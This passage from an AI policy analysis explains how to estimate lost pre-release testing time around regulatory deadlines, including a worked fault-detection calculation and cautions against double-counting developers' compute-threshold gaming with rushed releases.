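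Testing time is hard to observe. The best measure would be the number of days between testers receiving a nearly final model and its release, compared with what the developer had planned. Release dates alone don't show this, since a developer may launch early by dropping a feature rather than shortening tests. In the clearest case from the summer of 2025, OpenAI delayed GPT-OSS past the deadline to do more testing instead of rushing to release it beforehand, though one case can't show what other developers did.

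A forecaster can still estimate how losing testing time might affect the number of faults found. If four weeks of testing would find half of a model's serious faults, and testers find the same fraction of the remaining faults each week, three weeks would find about 41%. In the release example, one of the 40 models moves by two weeks. If half of that time comes out of testing, that model loses a week of testing and the other 39 lose none. Reporting only the average loss, about a fifth of a day per model, would hide that the whole loss falls on one model.

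A forecast can double-count threshold gaming and pre-deadline acceleration. A developer that stays under 10^25 FLOP has no systemic-risk duties to avoid by releasing early, so a forecaster shouldn't also assume that it hurried its release for that reason. If a smaller training run makes a model less capable, the forecast should include the reduction in danger as well as the loss of scrutiny. Experts who estimate the risk of catastrophe have usually already assumed that companies rush some launches and test some models poorly, so the forecaster should add only the part of the response that they left out.
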